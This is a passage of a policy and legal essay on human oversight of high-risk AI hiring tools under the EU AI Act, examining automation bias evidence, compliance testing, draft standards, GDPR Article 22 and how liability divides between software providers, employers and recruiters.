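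### Whether overseers correct bad outputs

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested oversight on professionals in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two types of AI model: "generic" models, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and "fair" models, which did not use either characteristic.

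The researchers then asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The professionals knew which type of model they had, and the researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning did not make them noticeably more sceptical. This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this gender bias disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while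 the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports Green, but participants had little reason to prevent discrimination. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever type they had. They could override the AI and knew about its bias, but may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. An employer could provide that guidance, but the experiment did not test how much it would help.

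The best reply to Green is that oversight can improve with design and testing. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people caught errors, including one at a US child-welfare hotline studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020). A technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores, and call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Training that exposes people to the system's mistakes also seems to help. The system can also offer a short list of answers that very probably contains the right one, with a person choosing only if the list has more than one entry. This has made decisions more accurate for some tasks, but it would be hard to apply to CVs, where there is often no single right answer.

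Fink suggests matching the overseer's role to what people do well. People can listen to the person affected, but they are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of outputs. A recruiter might add more by hearing an applicant explain a gap in their CV than by rereading 400 scores.

I think these replies refute the general claim that people cannot oversee AI systems. But they do not meet Green's demand for evidence, and they arguably strengthen it, because oversight that depends so much on design could easily fail in a workplace where nobody has tested it.

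### How to test for compliance

Evidence of this kind could come from compliance tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor using a checklist might check whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been trained on automation bias. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them, but an employer could tick every box while its recruiters miss most of the tool's errors.

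In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded how many bad outputs they caught and how often they stepped in correctly. For instance, the employer could invent 20 applications that the tool ranks wrongly and slip them into a normal week's work. If the recruiter corrected 12 of them, the undercorrection rate would be 8/20, or 40%. No checklist could give the employer this figure, although the Act does not specify whether 40% is acceptable.

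Such tests need people trained in empirical research, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Neither method solves the problem in the 80% example, because there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available.

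The split between provider and deployer makes testing harder. Before the first sale, the software firm can test its tool only with people standing in for its customers' recruiters, perhaps in a quiet room with 30 CVs. The employer can test under real conditions, but Article 26 does not explicitly require it to.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could specify some of these tests. Human oversight is now covered in a draft standard, prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, an article from the German technology association VDE, described a single planned standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it up, and the current draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging.

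The German standards body's edition of Part 3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It has sections on overseers' reaction time and overload, testing for automation bias, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. It also covers how to specify the measures a provider leaves to the deployer, and what the instructions for use should contain.

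DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. A final version does not appear to have come out by early December, but it could follow fairly quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive consultation. Any comments could then be addressed only in the next version.

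Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to current research, which would make the benchmark change with the evidence. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement empirically could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand something so expensive. A cheaper version would be a checklist that psychologists verify against current research. Part 3 partly does this with its section on testing, though automation bias is the only bias named in its headings.

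The standard will not bind deployers directly. Even providers may comply with Article 14 in other ways, and following the standard gives them a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal cites it. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the draft, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

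The standard could still affect deployers through the instructions for use. If it led the software firm to set a daily limit on CVs per recruiter, for example, the employer would have to take measures to respect that limit.

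## Who answers when oversight fails

No standard or test will prevent every failure. Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply, the CV tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment. Women who took parental leave fall to the bottom of the ranking, and the recruiter approves a shortlist that leaves most of them out. The software firm points to a sentence in its instructions warning recruiters not to rely too much on the ranking. The employer replies that it followed those instructions by having a recruiter reread 5% of the low-ranked CVs.

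Who answers for this depends on whether the question is who broke the Act, who compensates the rejected women, or who is blamed inside the company. The recruiter has no duties under Article 14 or 26, so no authority could fine them for breaching either, but they could still lose their job over the shortlist.

### Fines for the provider and the deployer

An authority could reject both companies' defences. Article 99(4), which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, sets the same maximum fine for breaching provider duties under Article 16, including the Article 14 design duty, as for breaching deployer duties under Article 26. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger "small mid-caps".

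The maximum fines can therefore differ widely. If the software firm is small, with a turnover of €10 million, it risks at most €300,000, while a retail customer with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for its part in the same shortlist.

The employer can argue that it followed the instructions, which satisfies Article 26(1), but it has a separate duty to assign a competent and supported overseer. Article 26(3) also leaves intact the employer's obligations under other laws, including the ban on discrimination. The software firm's defence depends on a warning being enough, which Laux and Ruschemeier doubt.

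When setting a fine, authorities consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how many people it affected and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. Under Article 85, a rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. The applicant would not receive any of the fine.

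### Proving automation bias

A discriminatory shortlist does not prove that the recruiter over-relied on the tool. Article 14(4)(b) is about awareness, which is an inner state, but courts regularly infer inner states, such as a defendant's intent. Laux and Ruschemeier think the greater difficulty is practical. A single decision rarely reveals a psychological bias, because the recruiter might have rejected the same women without the tool. To detect such a bias, researchers usually need many decisions and a controlled experiment, and re-enacting the recruiter's work for one legal case would probably cost too much.

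A standardised test could be cheaper, but nobody knows whether a useful one will be developed. Psychologists still disagree about how well the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour. Another problem is that it measures associations, whereas automation bias is mainly a matter of attention.

The software firm could argue that it only had to *enable* awareness, regardless of what the recruiter did with it. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree. They think the measures must work, and suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence of a breach. That evidence would help an authority show that something had gone wrong, but not which company was at fault, because a confusing screen and an excessive workload can both lead a recruiter to accept a bad ranking.

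Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. A psychologist could review what the recruiter learned about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. If the recruiter confirmed 60 rejections in ten minutes, they can't have read the CVs carefully. But the time stamps would not show what a careful recruiter would have decided. As the 80% example showed, people also may not agree on which shortlist was fair.

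The expert's employer may matter too. The Court of Justice relies heavily on the evidence the parties submit. In past cases involving scientific uncertainty, it has considered experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

This kind of review depends on logs. Under the articles in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, each company must keep the automatically generated logs under its control. The employer will normally hold them if the tool runs on its own servers, but a software firm that runs the tool as an online service may hold some or all of them. The six-month minimum for deployers is short for this purpose, because an employer that reviews its hiring once a year could find that half the logs are gone.

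The logs may also lack the relevant details. Article 12, on record-keeping, sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end times of each use and who verified the results. A CV-screening tool could comply without recording how long the recruiter looked at each application.

Article 86 entitles applicants to request from the employer a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer has an interest in how the explanation is worded, and neither Article 85 nor Article 86 entitles applicants to see the logs.

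### When an approved shortlist still counts as automated

Data protection law may remove the need to prove automation bias. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) broadly prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The employer would argue that the decision was not solely automated because a recruiter approved the shortlist.

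The Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) weakens that argument. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused the loan. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that this can be true even if the person responsible has real power to decide differently.

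They argue that a decision may therefore breach Article 22 even when the provider and the deployer have met their duties under the AI Act and the overseer is aware of automation bias. The AI Act regulates how the companies design the tool and organise oversight, while the Court looked at the whole process that led to the loan decision. So the recruiter's reason for relying on the tool may not matter. If the recruiter almost always agrees with the tool because it is very accurate, the ranking could still be decisive.

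The EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic in a 2021 joint opinion, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. They thought qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The employer could also distinguish its case from *SCHUFA* if the recruiter read every CV and regularly departed from the ranking. So Article 22 gives employers a reason to make oversight real, but it doesn't set a clear threshold for how much independent judgement is enough.

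If the shortlist counts as automated, the employer must rely on one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Consent seems a weak basis in hiring, since applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

The employer would normally answer for the breach, because it is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data. Laux and Ruschemeier concluded that the provider's oversight duties do not make it a joint controller without a specific contractual arrangement. The maximum GDPR fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The employer could therefore face a larger fine under data protection law than under the AI Act, while the provider faces none for this breach.

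Later case law has not narrowed *SCHUFA*. In February 2025, the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the controller actually applied to their data.

Lawmakers could still change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it in a separate package of changes to data protection law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February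 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, the existing Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* test apply.

### Who compensates the applicant

Fines under the AI Act do not directly compensate people harmed by AI, as Teichmann (2026) notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. In some cases, those people can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

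This helps a patient injured by a defective diagnostic system, but probably not the women missing from the shortlist. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for any professional purpose, even if the data is also used privately. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. The directive also does not generally cover deployers, although a deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

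The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring fault-based claims. According to Teichmann, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality when a company breached an AI Act duty designed to prevent the harm in question. But the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Unless a special regime applies, someone suing a deployer must therefore rely on national fault rules, and would usually have to prove that the deployer was careless and that this carelessness caused their loss. For example, a job applicant would struggle to show that a recruiter with twice as much time would have shortlisted her.

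Hiring discrimination falls under one of those special regimes. In *Dekker* (C-177/88), the Court of Justice held in 1990 that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on proof of fault. Under later EU equality directives, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Neither the software firm's warning nor the employer's compliance with the instructions would be a defence in itself.

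For the rejected applicant, the main routes compare as follows.

| Route | Who would answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under the AI Act | Software firm, employer or both | It brings no compensation |
| GDPR claim for damages | Normally the employer | Showing that the ranking was decisive and caused damage |
| Equality law | Employer | Finding facts that suggest discrimination |
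| Product liability | Software firm | Discrimination alone is not covered |
| National fault rules | Software firm or employer | Proving carelessness and its effect |

The employer may try to recover what it pays from the software firm, but its chances would depend largely on their contract. If the employer accepted standard terms that cap the firm's liability at a year's subscription fees, it could bear most of the cost of a defect it did not create.

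### Why the blame may fall on the recruiter

Inside the company, the recruiter is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the approval and they had a warning and an override button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology, even if that person had limited control over it.

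One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. Public accounts nevertheless focused on the pilots' mistakes. Case studies like this show how misplaced blame can arise, but not how often it does. Some overseers do deserve blame, such as a recruiter who notices that the tool is excluding mothers and approves the list anyway.

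Article 26(2) could help either the recruiter or the employer. It requires competence, training, authority and support, so the recruiter can argue that the employer failed to provide them. But an employer that has documented all four can more easily argue that the recruiter was able to intervene and didn't.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague on foot. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault. Ståhl and Romani demand that those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not workers, be accountable for new risks.

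Their example also shows that the overseer may need logs to prove that the system failed. But the demand does not settle how designers and deployers should divide responsibility. The software firm and the employer could agree that the recruiter is blameless and still dispute which of them is to blame.

### The case for dividing duties by control

Teichmann defends a division of duties based on four principles. The article is mainly about general-purpose AI, but the principles also apply to the CV tool:

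- **Control:** whoever controls a part of the system or its use should prevent the harm that can arise there. The software firm controls how the tool scores career gaps, and the employer controls the recruiter's workload.
- **Foreseeability:** each party should deal with the risks it can reasonably anticipate. Teichmann expects an employer using AI in hiring to foresee discrimination, and a hospital to foresee that doctors may over-rely on a diagnostic tool.
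- **Benefit:** those who profit should bear a matching share of the burden. The firm earns fees and the employer saves staff time.
- **Capability:** duties should go to those with the expertise and resources to fulfil them. The firm can retrain the model, while the employer can observe its own recruiters.

Teichmann argues that splitting oversight between Articles 14 and 26 is a strength. If the Act had put every duty on providers, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it. This is a good argument against making providers responsible for everything, but a weaker response to the mismatch argument, which is that only the provider has an explicit duty on automation bias even though both parties have some control.

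Teichmann also expects that nobody will be able to avoid responsibility by blaming others. That seems optimistic, because the principles can conflict and have no assigned weights. In the parental leave case, the firm was better able to correct the scoring, but the employer was better placed to notice who was missing from its shortlist.

Assigning responsibility by control alone could even support the tendency that Elish criticises. Teichmann assigns the duty to ensure effective oversight to whoever can intervene in real time, "typically the deployer or the person operating the system". Here, the person operating the system is the recruiter. The other principles weigh against making the recruiter responsible, since the recruiter gains little from the tool, cannot change it and may never see the overall selection rates.

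### What the fundamental rights assessment adds

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the risks of a high-risk system before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how they will implement human oversight, and what they will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

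The duty to carry out an assessment applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, except when they use critical infrastructure systems. It also applies to anyone who uses AI for the creditworthiness checks or the life and health insurance pricing listed in Annex III. A city council that uses the CV tool must therefore carry out an assessment, while an ordinary private employer need not. The employer may still need to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's information for that.

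The assessment would give the council a dated record of who was supposed to do what. If the council had identified career gaps as a risk and planned no check for them, it could hardly claim later that the problem was unforeseeable. But Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use", not evidence that they work. It also does not require the authority's approval before use, so it falls well short of the justification Green wants from public agencies.

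The penalties for failing to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 are less certain too. Article 99(4) does not list Article 27, although member states must provide penalties for any infringement of the Act. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, which are among the main deployers subject to the assessment.

The Digital Omnibus reduced the paperwork for fundamental rights impact assessments by letting deployers cross-reference a data protection assessment. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must produce a template for the fundamental rights assessments. They would be more useful for accountability if the template included a question about how many cases each overseer handles.

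### Proposals to close the gap

An explicit duty on deployers to address automation bias would be the most direct response to the mismatch. Laux and Ruschemeier want responsibility divided according to each party's actual influence on the causes of the bias. The employer in the example could then no longer argue that it only had to follow the instructions, and an authority could ask about workload without first deciding whether workload counts as "support". But the duty would require another amendment or a court willing to read it into Article 26(2), and it would not make the bias easier to prove.

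The Omnibus made a smaller change on discrimination. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that deployers can also cause bias. A new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but expressly does not require them to. The rule would make little difference to the women on parental leave, because sex is not one of the GDPR's special categories of data.

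Providers and deployers can divide responsibilities by contract without a new law. Teichmann proposes that the AI Office publish recommended clauses for general-purpose AI, under which providers would supply information, report newly discovered risks and help fix them, and customers would follow the usage instructions. The software firm and the employer could adopt similar terms, along with terms on access to logs and on who pays for which failure. But a small employer may have to accept whatever the firm offers, and a contract cannot remove an applicant's rights or stop an authority from fining either party. The firm may also resist terms that give it a say in how the employer processes data, because these could make it a joint controller under the GDPR.

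Joint testing by the provider and the employer would do the most to make responsibility easier to prove. The provider could supply wrongly ranked applications, including some with career gaps, for the employer to slip into its recruiter's work. Repeating the test with a lighter workload or a different interface would begin to show which company's choices affected whether the recruiter caught the errors. The testing would cost both companies money.

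Deployers may also fear the results of testing their human overseers with planted errors. An employer that learns its recruiter misses 40% of the errors, and changes nothing, has produced evidence of its own negligence. Article 99(7) partly offsets this risk, since authorities setting a fine must consider, where appropriate, what a company did to reduce the harm and whether it reported the breach itself.
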